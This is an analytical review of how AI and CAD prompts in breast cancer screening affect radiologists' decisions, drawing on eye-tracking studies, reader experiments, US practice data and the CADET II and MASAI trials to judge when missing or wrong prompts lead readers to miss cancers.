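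Small tumours accounted for most of the drop in detection. With AI, the readers detected 119 invasive cancers of up to 15 mm and 128 larger ones, compared with 134 of each without AI. The double reading took an average of 13 seconds per examination with AI and 21 seconds without it, though some of the time saved may have come from seeing the images for the second time.

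## Why does a wrong or missing prompt change a reader's decision?

A reader who misses a cancer because of the software may have overlooked it, or may have seen it and dismissed it. The Nottingham and Swedish results fit both explanations. The difference matters because searching the image more thoroughly does little to help a reader who has already seen the cancer and dismissed it.

Researchers have proposed several ways a wrong or missing prompt could change a reader's decision. Readers may search unmarked areas less, take a missing mark as reassurance, stay close to the category the software suggests, or leave some of their work to the software. More than one of these can happen in the same reading, so they are hard to separate.

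### Looking at less of the breast

The most detailed evidence on how readers search comes from the Dutch eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues. Twelve breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years' experience read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without Transpara. The software gave each examination a risk category, and readers could switch on marks that showed the score of each suspicious region.

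| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

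The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. Readers put such a pair in the wrong order about 7% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

The researchers counted part of the breast as looked at if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a point where the radiologist's eyes paused. On a screen 60 cm away, that is a circle about 5 cm across. Even without AI, the radiologists looked directly at only a ninth of the breast and must have taken in the rest with their peripheral vision. With AI, the area they looked at directly was about a seventh smaller.

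In a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the researchers write that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" with AI. The radiologists did not look at the lesion any sooner when they had the software. The researchers suggest that the radiologists began with their usual search while keeping the software's category for the examination in mind.

Reading time stayed at about 30 seconds, so a reader who spends an extra second on one area has a second less for everything else. This shift in gaze helps if the software has marked the cancer, because the reader loses only a look at harmless tissue. If the software has marked a harmless spot instead, the cancer gets less attention. If it has marked nothing and given the examination a low rating, the reader may stop searching earlier.

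The averages in the table cover all 150 examinations, so they mostly reflect cases where the software was right. When the software had missed a cancer, the Nottingham readers' eyes paused slightly less often, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they put less effort into searching (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

A rough calculation suggests that a narrower search explains only part of the harm. If readers' chance of detecting a cancer the computer missed had fallen in proportion to the area they looked at, the Nottingham readers' sensitivity on those cancers would have dropped from 71% to about 61% (71% × 9.5 ÷ 11.1), but it dropped to 39%. The calculation uses the reduction in area measured in Dutch readers, who used different software, and it assumes that people search evenly, which they don't. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that something else contributed.

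Alberdi and colleagues (2005) found no evidence in the British studies that readers paid less attention to cases without marks, but they had no eye-tracking data and could easily have missed such an effect. Their later analysis of individual features showed that readers with CAD were 4.7 percentage points less likely to note an unprompted cancer feature on the form, at any level of suspicion. A reader might leave a feature off the form because they never saw it, or because they saw it and thought it was nothing.

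### Taking a missing mark as reassurance

For the same 2005 paper, researchers spent about a month in total watching British readers use CAD in the trial and in everyday screening. They filmed the sessions, asked readers to think aloud and later discussed the difficult cases with them.

The trial's organisers had told readers to use the prompts only as a guide to where to look, and to judge for themselves whether a spot was suspicious. The observers saw some readers treat the prompts as a second opinion. One reader, reading the mammogram of a woman with dense breasts, said that the spot did not look like a mass and that without the prompt "I'd probably let it go", but that she would probably recall the woman because of it. Other readers used the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall.

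Readers also tried to explain the software's behaviour. Over time they formed expectations about which features it would mark, which the researchers call a "biography" of the tool. They often said they had expected a particular mark, and sometimes dismissed it because they had already decided the feature was benign. A reader with such expectations can also draw conclusions from a missing mark.

These observations are good evidence that readers sometimes used missing marks in this way, but they don't show how often. Asking readers to think aloud may also have led them to give reasons for decisions they would otherwise have made without much thought.

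In the trial, readers chose between four answers for each case: recall, probably recall, probably not recall, and no recall. According to the 2004 paper by Alberdi and colleagues, readers' answers for the same case differed between the sessions with and without CAD about 28% of the time. When readers had been unsure about a normal case without CAD, their answer with CAD tended to be closer to "no recall". There was no such pattern for cancers.

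That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected cases that readers had been unsure about in one session and then looked at how the same readers judged those cases in the other. Most normal cases look normal to readers on most readings, so a reader who hesitated over one would often be more confident on another reading, with or without CAD.

The later experiments give stronger evidence that readers change their minds about things they have already seen. In Milan, readers changed correct decisions to match wrong advice that they saw only after they had finished reading the case, so a poor search cannot explain the changes. In Sweden, most of the decisions that readers reversed were on examinations they had been unsure about when reading alone. They had noticed something the first time, although the study cannot show whether they noticed it again.

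The software could also affect a reader who never reverses a decision to recall. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who know that CAD output is coming may be less cautious in their first judgement. Without CAD, a reader might recall a woman because of a vague shadow, but with CAD the same reader might provisionally pass the case and wait to see whether the software marks the shadow. If the shadow is a cancer and no mark appears, the provisional decision stands and the cancer is missed because of the software, even though the reader followed the instructions and did not change the decision.

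This is a conjecture, and recall decisions alone could not confirm it, because readers who wait for the software and readers who are reassured by it would show the same pattern. Both would recall fewer unmarked cases and about as many marked cases as before, as happened with normal cases in the trial.

### Is it rational to trust a blank printout?

CAD put at least one mark on most cases, so Alberdi and colleagues argue that the absence of marks could be more informative than their presence, and that relying on it might be a rational strategy.

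The make-up of the British test sets provides a check on this argument. Cancers made up between 8% (1 of 12) and 25% (2 of 8) of the unmarked cases in the trial's sets, compared with 33% (9 of 27) in Study 1, the follow-up experiment with many CAD errors.

The next table compares these figures with how common cancer was overall. The trial figures are approximate because the published counts are ranges. The last row applies the trial's rates to ordinary screening, where about 8 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer.

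| Setting | Cancers among all cases | Cancers without marks | Normal cases without marks | Cancers among unmarked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, all three sets | 33% | about 8% | about 21% | about 15% |
| Study 1 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Screening, at the trial's rates | 0.8% | 8% | 21% | 0.3% |

In the trial, 33% of all cases were cancers, compared with 15% of cases with a blank printout, so readers could reasonably find a blank printout somewhat reassuring. In Study 1, the figures were 50% and 33%. A blank printout still indicated a lower chance of cancer, but that chance was about twice as high as in the trial.

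Nobody had warned the readers, who were still relying on what they had learned in the trial. Of the 10 who answered the questionnaire afterwards, 8 thought the proportion of cancers was no higher in the new set than in the trial sets.

One figure in the 2004 paper by Alberdi and colleagues conflicts with this calculation. According to the text, CAD left 27% of the normal cases in Study 1 unmarked, but the table of cases lists 18 of 30, or 60%. At 27%, only 8 normal cases would have been unmarked, and more than half of the unmarked cases would have been cancers. The table is probably correct, because its columns add up to 60 cases and several readers noticed fewer distracting marks than in the trial.

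In ordinary screening, only about 3 in 1,000 blank printouts would be followed by a cancer. This is mostly because cancer is rare. Of every 1,000 women, 992 have no detectable cancer, so software that left cases blank at random would be right about its blanks more than 99% of the time. Everyday experience can therefore make readers trust a blank printout more than the software's performance justifies.

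There is a more basic problem with the argument that relying on a missing mark is rational. Readers don't need help with most cases. They need it when they have found something and can't decide what it is, and CAD was much less reliable on such cancers than on average. The worth of a missing mark depends on how often the software misses cancers of that particular sort:

odds of cancer after = odds before × (share of such cancers that the software misses ÷ share of such harmless findings that it leaves unmarked)

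Suppose a reader thinks a shadow has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software leaves 90% of similar harmless shadows unmarked, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the software doesn't mark the shadow, a reader who believes that CAD misses 10% of cancers would lower the chance to about 1%. But in the trial, CAD correctly marked only 4, or at most 8, of the 15 harder cancers. At those rates, the chance should fall only to between 5% and 8%.

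A reader who relies on the software's general reputation would therefore dismiss the shadow, while one who knew its record on difficult cancers might still recall the woman. The first reader is right to give the missing mark some weight, but gives it far too much in the cases where it affects the decision.

That makes the official advice to ignore missing marks hard to defend as well as hard to follow. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues point out that this advice could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it asks readers to throw away useful information. They also doubt that readers could follow it, since readers may react to a missing mark without realising it.

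### Can radiologists work out what a prompt means?

To use a prompt rationally, a reader must combine its result with the software's error rates and the prevalence of cancer. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) describes an experiment that tested this skill without showing any mammograms.

Twenty-eight radiologists, only three of them mammography specialists, estimated the chance that a mammogram they had not seen showed cancer. They knew whether CAD had called it positive or negative, how common cancer was among the patients (0.5% or 5%), what share of cancers CAD detected (95% or 100%) and how often it raised a false alarm (five rates from 5% to 95%). Each radiologist made 20 estimates.

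The estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high, and did not depend significantly on how common cancer was. The radiologists took the false alarm rate into account when the CAD result was positive, but not when it was negative.

The false alarm rate affects how much a negative result should reassure a reader, even though a negative result cannot be a false alarm. For example, software might detect 95% of cancers in a group where 0.5% of women have cancer. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of normal cases, a negative result lowers the chance of cancer from 0.5% to about 0.03%. If it raises a false alarm on 95% of normal cases, it leaves 5% of cancers and 5% of normal cases unmarked, so the chance of cancer after a negative result is still 0.5%.

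The experiment is less useful for judging whether a missing mark reassures readers too much. After negative results, the radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer, which seems to be the opposite of what too much reassurance would cause. But the true chance was never above 5% in those trials, so they had hardly any room to underestimate it. Estimating a percentage is also a different task from deciding what to do about a doubtful shadow.

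The experimenters gave the same problems to 25 people without medical training and also asked them whether to recall the patient. They recalled 83% of patients after a positive result and 38% after a negative one. They recalled some patients even when the chance of cancer was zero because the software detected every cancer and had marked the mammogram negative. Their average confidence was 71%.

Giving readers more information about the software may not solve the problem. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson in which more than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms with the help of CAD marks. The researchers concluded that making the software more transparent impaired people's decisions.

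### Staying close to a suggested category

A rating gives the reader an answer as well as a place to look. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen beforehand, even when that number is a poor guide. A radiologist who sees "BI-RADS 2" before looking at the images might start from 2 and adjust too little.

The experiments with deliberately wrong ratings are consistent with anchoring, but also with readers simply trusting the AI's opinion. In Cologne, inexperienced readers tended to choose categories that were too high, and in the online experiment readers made their largest average errors on the breasts where the AI's rating was most wrong.

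If anchoring were the main cause, wrong advice should do much more harm when readers see it before forming an opinion than after. In the Milan study, readers followed wrong advice about a third of the time in both cases. The rate for advice seen first probably overstates its influence, because some readers would have chosen that category anyway. Seeing the advice first therefore made little difference, which suggests that readers treated it as evidence from a competent colleague. With only six readers, though, the study could have missed a modest effect of order.

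### Saving effort

People may also rely on software because checking everything themselves takes effort. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which students monitored a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, but many still followed the aid when those instruments contradicted it.

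The students in the simulator could have avoided every such error by reading another dial. A mammogram reader has no instrument that is always right, and looking longer at a faint shadow may not show what it is. Laziness is therefore a less convincing explanation for errors in mammography than in the simulator. Researchers often call this behaviour "complacency", but according to the chapter, that word blames the user for a problem that may lie in the tool's design.

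The Dutch radiologists took as long with AI as without it, so they don't seem to have reduced their effort overall. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured readers and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores made them look again. If so, they shifted effort from low-scoring to high-scoring cases, which is efficient as long as the scores are right. She considers the risk from wrong output relatively low because AI has matched radiologists' accuracy in several studies. But equal average accuracy offers little protection if the software misses the same difficult cancers as the reader.

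How much people rely on software also depends on what they believe about it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three visual-search experiments in which CAD marks could make people rely too much on the software. The way the researchers described CAD's fallibility made no difference in the first experiment, but a stronger message reduced over-reliance in the second. A similar message did the same in the third, where targets were rarer. Since a warning can reduce over-reliance, the marks' automatic effect on where people look can't be its only cause.

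Older CAD often added to readers' work because they had to consider many false marks. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that this may leave readers with less time and attention for cancers that the software has not marked. This is consistent with the experiment by Zheng et al., in which less accurate marks made radiologists miss more of the unmarked abnormalities.

False marks could make a correct mark less convincing. A reader who sees several marks on obviously harmless spots may assume that the mark on a doubtful spot is equally worthless. In the 2008 paper, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the best readers may have instinctively learned to become less suspicious of a marginally suspicious feature when it was marked. This is a guess, but it would explain why the best readers in the trial seemed to do worse on moderately difficult cancer features that CAD had marked correctly.

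## Which readers are misled most?

In the British trial, CAD seemed to hinder the best readers most. In the Cologne experiment with deliberately wrong ratings, the least experienced radiologists did worst. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the British trial ranked readers by skill and the Cologne experiment ranked them by experience.

### Beginners in Cologne

The evidence that beginners are misled most comes mainly from the Cologne experiment. Dratsch and colleagues gave each radiologist a bias score, which increased the more the reader followed suggestions that were too high. The table shows each group's average score, with the standard deviation in brackets to show how much individual readers differed. The 95% confidence intervals in the last column are calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

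| Average experience of mammography | Readers | Bias score | Right after any wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 4.0 (1.8) | 20% (10 to 29%) |
| 13 months | 11 | 2.4 (1.5) | 25% (17 to 33%) |
| 130 months | 5 | 1.2 (0.8) | 46% (34 to 57%) |

Beginners had significantly higher bias scores than both other groups, though the difference from readers with 13 months' experience was only just significant (p = 0.044). Individual scores also overlapped a good deal. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random reader with 13 months' experience would have a higher bias score than a random beginner about one time in four.

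The readers with 13 months' experience were about halfway between the other groups on the bias score, but after a wrong suggestion they were right almost as rarely as the beginners. The bias score covers only suggestions that were too high, so these readers may have resisted those better than the beginners and still gone wrong on suggestions that were too low, which matter more for patients.

*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that experience weakened the effect of wrong suggestions without removing it. That is probably true, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish it, because radiologists with ten years' experience would have read these mammograms better than beginners even without software. If beginners reading alone would have been right on 40% of the 12 wrongly rated mammograms, and very experienced radiologists on 66%, then wrong suggestions would have lowered both groups' accuracy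 by about 20 points, and experience would have given no protection. The bias scores are better evidence because they measure errors in the direction of the suggestion.

### Low confidence

The beginners gave the software's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They were also less confident in their own mammogram ratings than the other two groups. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this lack of confidence may have made them more likely to accept incorrect prompts.

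Research on other kinds of advice has found similar patterns. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed. It also cites Lee and Moray (1992), who found that people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

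Relying on the software was reasonable for a beginner. It was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms (70%) in the main part of the experiment, while the published percentages imply that beginners were right on about 62% and the most experienced readers on about 71%. A beginner who copied every suggestion would have done better than the average beginner. Still, 9 out of 10 was too high a rating for software that was right 70% of the time. The 10 correct suggestions at the start had probably encouraged the high rating.

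In the Cologne experiment, the more experienced readers were also more confident, so the effects of experience and confidence can't be separated. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating them because all its readers were beginners. Ten radiology residents in Craiova, Romania, with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging, rated 223 breasts alone and scored their confidence in each rating from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw their ratings again alongside a commercial AI system's output and could change them.

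Residents changed their category in 23.3% of the readings where their confidence had been 1, 27.0% where it had been 2, and 3.6% where it had been 5, so the same people kept some opinions and changed others depending on how sure they had been.

Some of these changes would have happened without AI, because people who are unsure often change their minds on a second look. The study had no second reading without AI for comparison, but the direction of the changes suggests that the software had a strong influence. Residents lowered 67 ratings and raised 12 when it reported no findings, and raised 63 and lowered 3 when it reported high suspicion. They also had to give a reason for each change, and for about a third of the 216 category changes they said they had trusted the AI over their own judgement.

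Unsure readers changed their minds more often, but the study doesn't show that they were misled more often. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the rating closer to the consensus of two experts and 80 took it further away. Cîrlig and colleagues did not plant any errors in the software's output, and they do not report how many of the 80 changes followed a mistake by the software.

### Experienced readers who were misled

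Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in error between the more and less experienced of their 92 radiologists, whether they measured experience by how often or how recently someone had read mammograms. Their measure of error weakens this result because it let ratings that were too high cancel out those that were too low.

Their record of how readers reached each decision is more useful. Readers who followed a wrong rating, whether too high or too low, came from all levels of experience, with no clear pattern. Readers who looked at a wrong rating and still chose the right category were proportionally most common among those who read fewer than 5 mammograms a week and those who read more than 50. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier work that could explain this. It found that novices may reject advice because they don't understand it, and experts because they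 feel accountable for their own decisions.

However, few readers in the experiment had much practice. Only 26% read more than 20 mammograms a week. The NHS minimum of 5,000 cases a year is about 96 a week, and even the experiment's top category starts at about half that rate. The study mostly compared occasional readers with each other and might have found a difference if it had included more specialists.

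The Nottingham readers were specialists with a median of 14 years' experience (interquartile range 7 to 25), according to Taib and colleagues. Their sensitivity on cancers that the software missed still fell from 71% to 39% when they read with AI. All ten probably did worse, including those with 25 years' experience or more. Stricter reading in the second round may explain part of the fall, but long experience clearly didn't prevent a large drop.

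These readers knew mammography well but hardly knew the software. More practice with it might have taught them what it tends to miss, but could also have made them trust it more. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the Viennese breast radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced radiologists used to software that works well might not notice when an update changes its performance.

### How much a reader has to lose

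A missing prompt can't make a reader miss a cancer that they would have missed anyway. Skilled readers therefore have more correct decisions to lose, and a comparison in percentage points can make them look more easily misled than they are. A fairer measure is the share of correct decisions that the software's error overturns:

share overturned = (accuracy alone − accuracy with the wrong prompt) ÷ accuracy alone

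For the Nottingham readers this is (71 − 39) ÷ 71, or 45%, if the software caused the whole fall and the medians are treated as averages.

*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports that, without AI, radiology trainees had a sensitivity of 53.3% and radiologists with up to 10 years' experience had 72.2%. If missing prompts overturned 45% of correct recalls in both groups, sensitivity would fall to 29% for the trainees and 40% for the radiologists. The radiologists would lose 32 points and the trainees 24, although both groups would be equally easy to mislead.

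This makes the Cologne result more convincing in one respect, because the beginners had higher bias scores than the experienced radiologists even though they probably had fewer correct ratings to lose.

It does much less to explain why only the best British readers seemed to do worse with CAD. According to Povyakalo and colleagues, the six most discriminating readers recalled the 15 harder cancers in 36 of 89 decisions without CAD. With CAD, their sensitivity on these cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points, a loss of a little over a third of their correct recalls. The other 44 readers also had many correct recalls to lose. They made 193 on the same cancers without CAD, and would have lost about 69 if CAD had overturned the same share.

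The trial's totals rule out a loss that large. Excluding the 44 readers' gain on easier cancers and the six readers' loss on harder ones, the remaining decisions about cancers show a net change of about −1. The six readers missed only 21 of the easier cancers without CAD, so they could have gained at most 21 there, and the other 44 could therefore have lost at most about 22 on the harder ones. Either CAD hindered the best readers more, or much of their loss was regression to the mean, which would affect them far more than a group of 44.

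### Experience and ability

Povyakalo and colleagues ranked readers by their results on the test cases, not by years of experience, so their six best readers may or may not have been highly experienced. Experience and ability are only loosely related.

In the microcalcification study, the only significant difference by position and years in post was that trainees had lower sensitivity than radiologists in their first 10 years. The only significant difference by workload was in specificity, which was 74.6% for radiologists who read up to 20 cases a week and 58.8% for those who read 101 to 200. The groups were small, and busy readers may have been more willing to recall patients, but ranking readers by years or workload would not match ranking them by skill.

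Readers with almost the same experience can also respond to software very differently. Among the ten Romanian residents, one changed 4.9% of ratings after seeing the AI's output and another changed 13.9%. One resident raised 14 ratings and lowered 2, and might be especially open to false alarms. Another raised 7 and lowered 23, and might be especially open to false reassurance. The length of their training would not reveal these tendencies.

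### Dismissing a false mark and noticing a missing one

Experience may protect readers from only some wrong prompts. In the Cologne study, it reduced bias towards suggestions that were too high. In the study of brain scans, false marks misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. The veterans in Nottingham handled false prompts well but did badly when the computer missed a cancer, a contrast Clauser also points out.

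A plausible reason is that a false mark or an exaggerated rating directs the reader to something specific, and a radiologist who has seen thousands of harmless shadows can recognise another one. When the software misses a cancer, the reader has nothing specific to check, so knowing what harmless tissue looks like doesn't help. An experienced reader may also have good reason to trust the all-clear, since the software is nearly always right about unmarked cases in ordinary screening.

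But other results don't fit. In the online experiment, readers at every level of experience followed ratings that were too high. In the British trial, the best readers did worse on moderately difficult cancer features that CAD had marked correctly. Stricter reading in the second round could also explain part of the Nottingham pattern.

### Doubt about a particular case

The residents' confidence ratings suggest another way to reconcile the studies. Readers may be misled most when they are unsure about the case at hand, and that uncertainty depends on both the reader and the mammogram. Beginners are unsure about many ordinary mammograms, so they are open to wrong advice on most of them. Experienced readers are unsure about only a few, but these tend to be the difficult cancers that software also misses.

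The Swedish results support this, because the three experienced radiologists there also changed their minds mainly on examinations they had been unsure about.

On this account, beginners would be misled most in an experiment that gives wrong ratings to a range of mammograms, as in Cologne, while veterans would also show large losses in one that uses cancers missed by real software. The results so far match, but neither experiment was designed to test this account. In a proper test, beginners and veterans would record their confidence in each case before seeing any prompt, and researchers would then compare how often each group accepted wrong output at the same level of confidence.

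The available studies also provide little evidence on whether incorrect prompts mislead trainees more than specialists. The Nottingham and Swedish studies, which used real software errors on cancers, included no trainees, and the Romanian study included no specialists. The Milan experiment had radiologists at three levels of experience, but only two at each level, so one unusual reader could have changed a group's result. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* compared two trainees with two general radiologists, who had 6 and 12 years' experience. The trainees did worst both with and without AI, and their sensitivity improved significantly with it, but the study did not test what happened when the software was wrong.

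AuntMinnie reports that Clauser asks for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, and for research into how automation bias affects learning. An experienced radiologist who becomes too reliant on software has at least learned to read without it. The studies of trainees lasted for one or two reading sessions, too short to show whether people who learn with prompts from the start become better or worse at spotting the software's mistakes.

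## Does this harm show up in routine screening?

In the laboratory studies that used real software errors, readers saw dozens of cancers in a few sittings, and their answers did not affect any woman's care. Screening readers work through thousands of normal mammograms, and missing a cancer can harm a patient. Studies of routine screening now cover millions of mammograms, but few can isolate the cancers that the software missed.

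### What changes outside the laboratory

The biggest difference in routine screening is that the software rarely misses a cancer that a reader could have found. The Nottingham readers saw 14 such cancers in a single set of cases. If software misses one in ten detectable cancers, a reader who reads the NHS minimum number of cases would need more than three years to see that many.

Readers in routine screening also make fewer correct recalls that the software could overturn. A false recall has no consequences in an experiment, so readers recall far more readily there than in screening. A reader as strict as screening demands would probably fail to recall many of the faint cancers with or without software.

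Radiologists in routine screening also usually have earlier mammograms to compare, which those in the Dutch eye-tracking study did not. A spot that has grown since the last screen is a clue that doesn't depend on the software.

Other differences could make the harm larger. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. In an editorial quoted by Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, he estimates that about 0.4% of screened women in North America have cancer, compared with half the cases in the Dutch experiment. A reader who expects almost no cancers may need less reassurance from the software to dismiss a doubtful shadow. Years of seeing the software correctly leave normal mammograms unmarked could also build more trust than a few laboratory sessions.

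Some programmes also use AI scores to decide which mammograms only one person reads, so a cancer that the software scores too low loses its second reader as well as its prompt. *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 Danish screening examinations, reports sensitivity of 65.6% for the first readers, 61.6% for the second readers and 72.0% for the final decision after consensus. Losing the second reader would therefore lower sensitivity by something like 6 to 10 points for an average cancer, even if the remaining reader ignored the software's score.

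### CAD in American practice

Widespread use of CAD in the United States served as a large, unplanned test of the technology. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium links records from American mammography centres to cancer registries. Its early records cover 43 centres in three states from 1998 to 2002, when seven of the centres introduced the R2 ImageChecker. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) analysed a longer, overlapping period. According to NEJM Clinician, its results cover 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD.

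Both of these analyses mostly cover film mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Of these radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without.

| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
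|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven centres, before and after CAD, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| 25 centres, before and after CAD, 1998–2006 | no change | no change | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| 107 of these radiologists, who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The seven centres provide the clearest sign of harm from false marks. After they introduced CAD, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and they performed about 20% more biopsies, while the number of cancers they found rose from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The longer study found a much smaller rise in false recalls, about half a percentage point, and Lehman and colleagues found none. The results may differ because readers learned to dismiss the marks or the software improved, but the studies also covered different centres and years.

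These data provide very little evidence on whether missing marks mislead readers. The seven centres had only 156 cancers after they introduced CAD. If the software failed to mark a quarter of them, as in the British trial, about 39 cancers had no mark. A 20-point drop in sensitivity for those cancers would have meant that readers missed 8 more and that overall sensitivity fell by 5 points. The confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD ran from 77% to 89%, too wide to show a loss of that size. A reliable comparison of overall sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

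### The same radiologists with and without CAD

The last row of the table is the strongest hint of missed cancers in practice. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower with CAD, and the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Each radiologist was compared with themselves, so differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the gap.

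However, this result depends on roughly 15 cancers. These radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD but only 45,990 without. At the study's average of 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, the unaided readings would have included about 230 cancers. At a sensitivity of 89.6%, the radiologists missed about 24 of these, and at 83.3% they would have missed about 39.

The mammograms also differed. Most of the contrast came from radiologists who worked at some sites with CAD and at others without it, and Lehman and colleagues note that CAD may have been used on harder examinations. They adjusted for age, time since the last mammogram and race or ethnicity, but those adjustments may not account for every difference between sites. They advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

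Missing marks would also have to cause many errors to explain the whole gap. If CAD missed a quarter of the cancers and gave no help with the others, readers' detection of the unmarked ones would have to fall by 25 points (6.3 ÷ 0.25). The British follow-up experiments found a gap that large on unmarked cancers, but stricter readers probably inflated it. If CAD missed only a tenth of the cancers, the fall would have to be 63 points. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to something else, such as differences between the sites.

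Across all 271 radiologists, the interval cancer rate was 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without, a difference well within the range of chance. Since no one recorded whether CAD had marked each cancer, none of the American results can show whether readers were especially likely to miss the unmarked ones.

### The English trial of CAD as a second reader

The Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II) tested CAD prospectively in the English screening programme. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to ordinary double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Giving most women both allowed the researchers to compare the two methods on the same mammograms.

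According to NEJM Clinician, the comparison included 28,204 women, 227 of whom had cancers detected. Double reading found 199 of these and a single reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women than double reading did, 3.9% against 3.4%.

Double reading and single reading with CAD found nearly the same number of cancers, but each found some that the other missed, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*. If at least one method found each of the 227 cancers, then 170 were found by both (199 + 198 − 227), 29 by double reading only, and 28 by the single reader with CAD only.

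CADET II does not show how much CAD misled its readers. A single reader with CAD might have missed 29 cancers because the software reassured them or because one reader finds fewer cancers than two. The trial would have needed a single reader without CAD to separate these explanations. Its count also leaves out cancers that neither method found. The harm would be greatest there if CAD failed to mark a faint tumour and the second reader also missed it.

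### The Swedish randomised trial

The best evidence on deep-learning software comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by Transpara. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read examinations the software scored from 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the software's prompts available to them.

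| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true rate with AI could be up to 18% higher or about a third lower. This met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, that AI should not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, readers with AI also found more cancers at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0) with 44% less reading work.

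This is good evidence that the whole arrangement did not harm women on average. It is much weaker evidence that readers did not miss cancers the software rated too low, because the result is consistent with a substantial drop in detection of those cancers.

Suppose Transpara performed in Sweden as it did in Norway. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 1.7, the one used in the Swedish trial, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of Norwegian cancers found at screening and lower scores to the other 12.9%. Each arm of the trial had about 53,000 women. Ordinary double reading found about 265 cancers in its arm, so about 34 of those would have scored below 10. If low scores had led readers to reverse 45% of the correct recalls for such cancers, the largest share the Nottingham results allow, readers with AI would have missed about 15 more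 of them.

The trial recorded about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Its confidence interval corresponds to about 60 to 110 in the AI arm. Fifteen extra misses could therefore have gone unnoticed if the prompts had helped readers find more cancers elsewhere. Some of the 15 would also have been found only at the next screen, so they would not have counted as interval cancers.

Even if women with low scores had a visible excess of interval cancers, the cause could be either the score or the use of one reader instead of two. To attribute the excess to the score, researchers would need the software's scores for women in both arms and a group whose low-scoring examinations still went to two readers.

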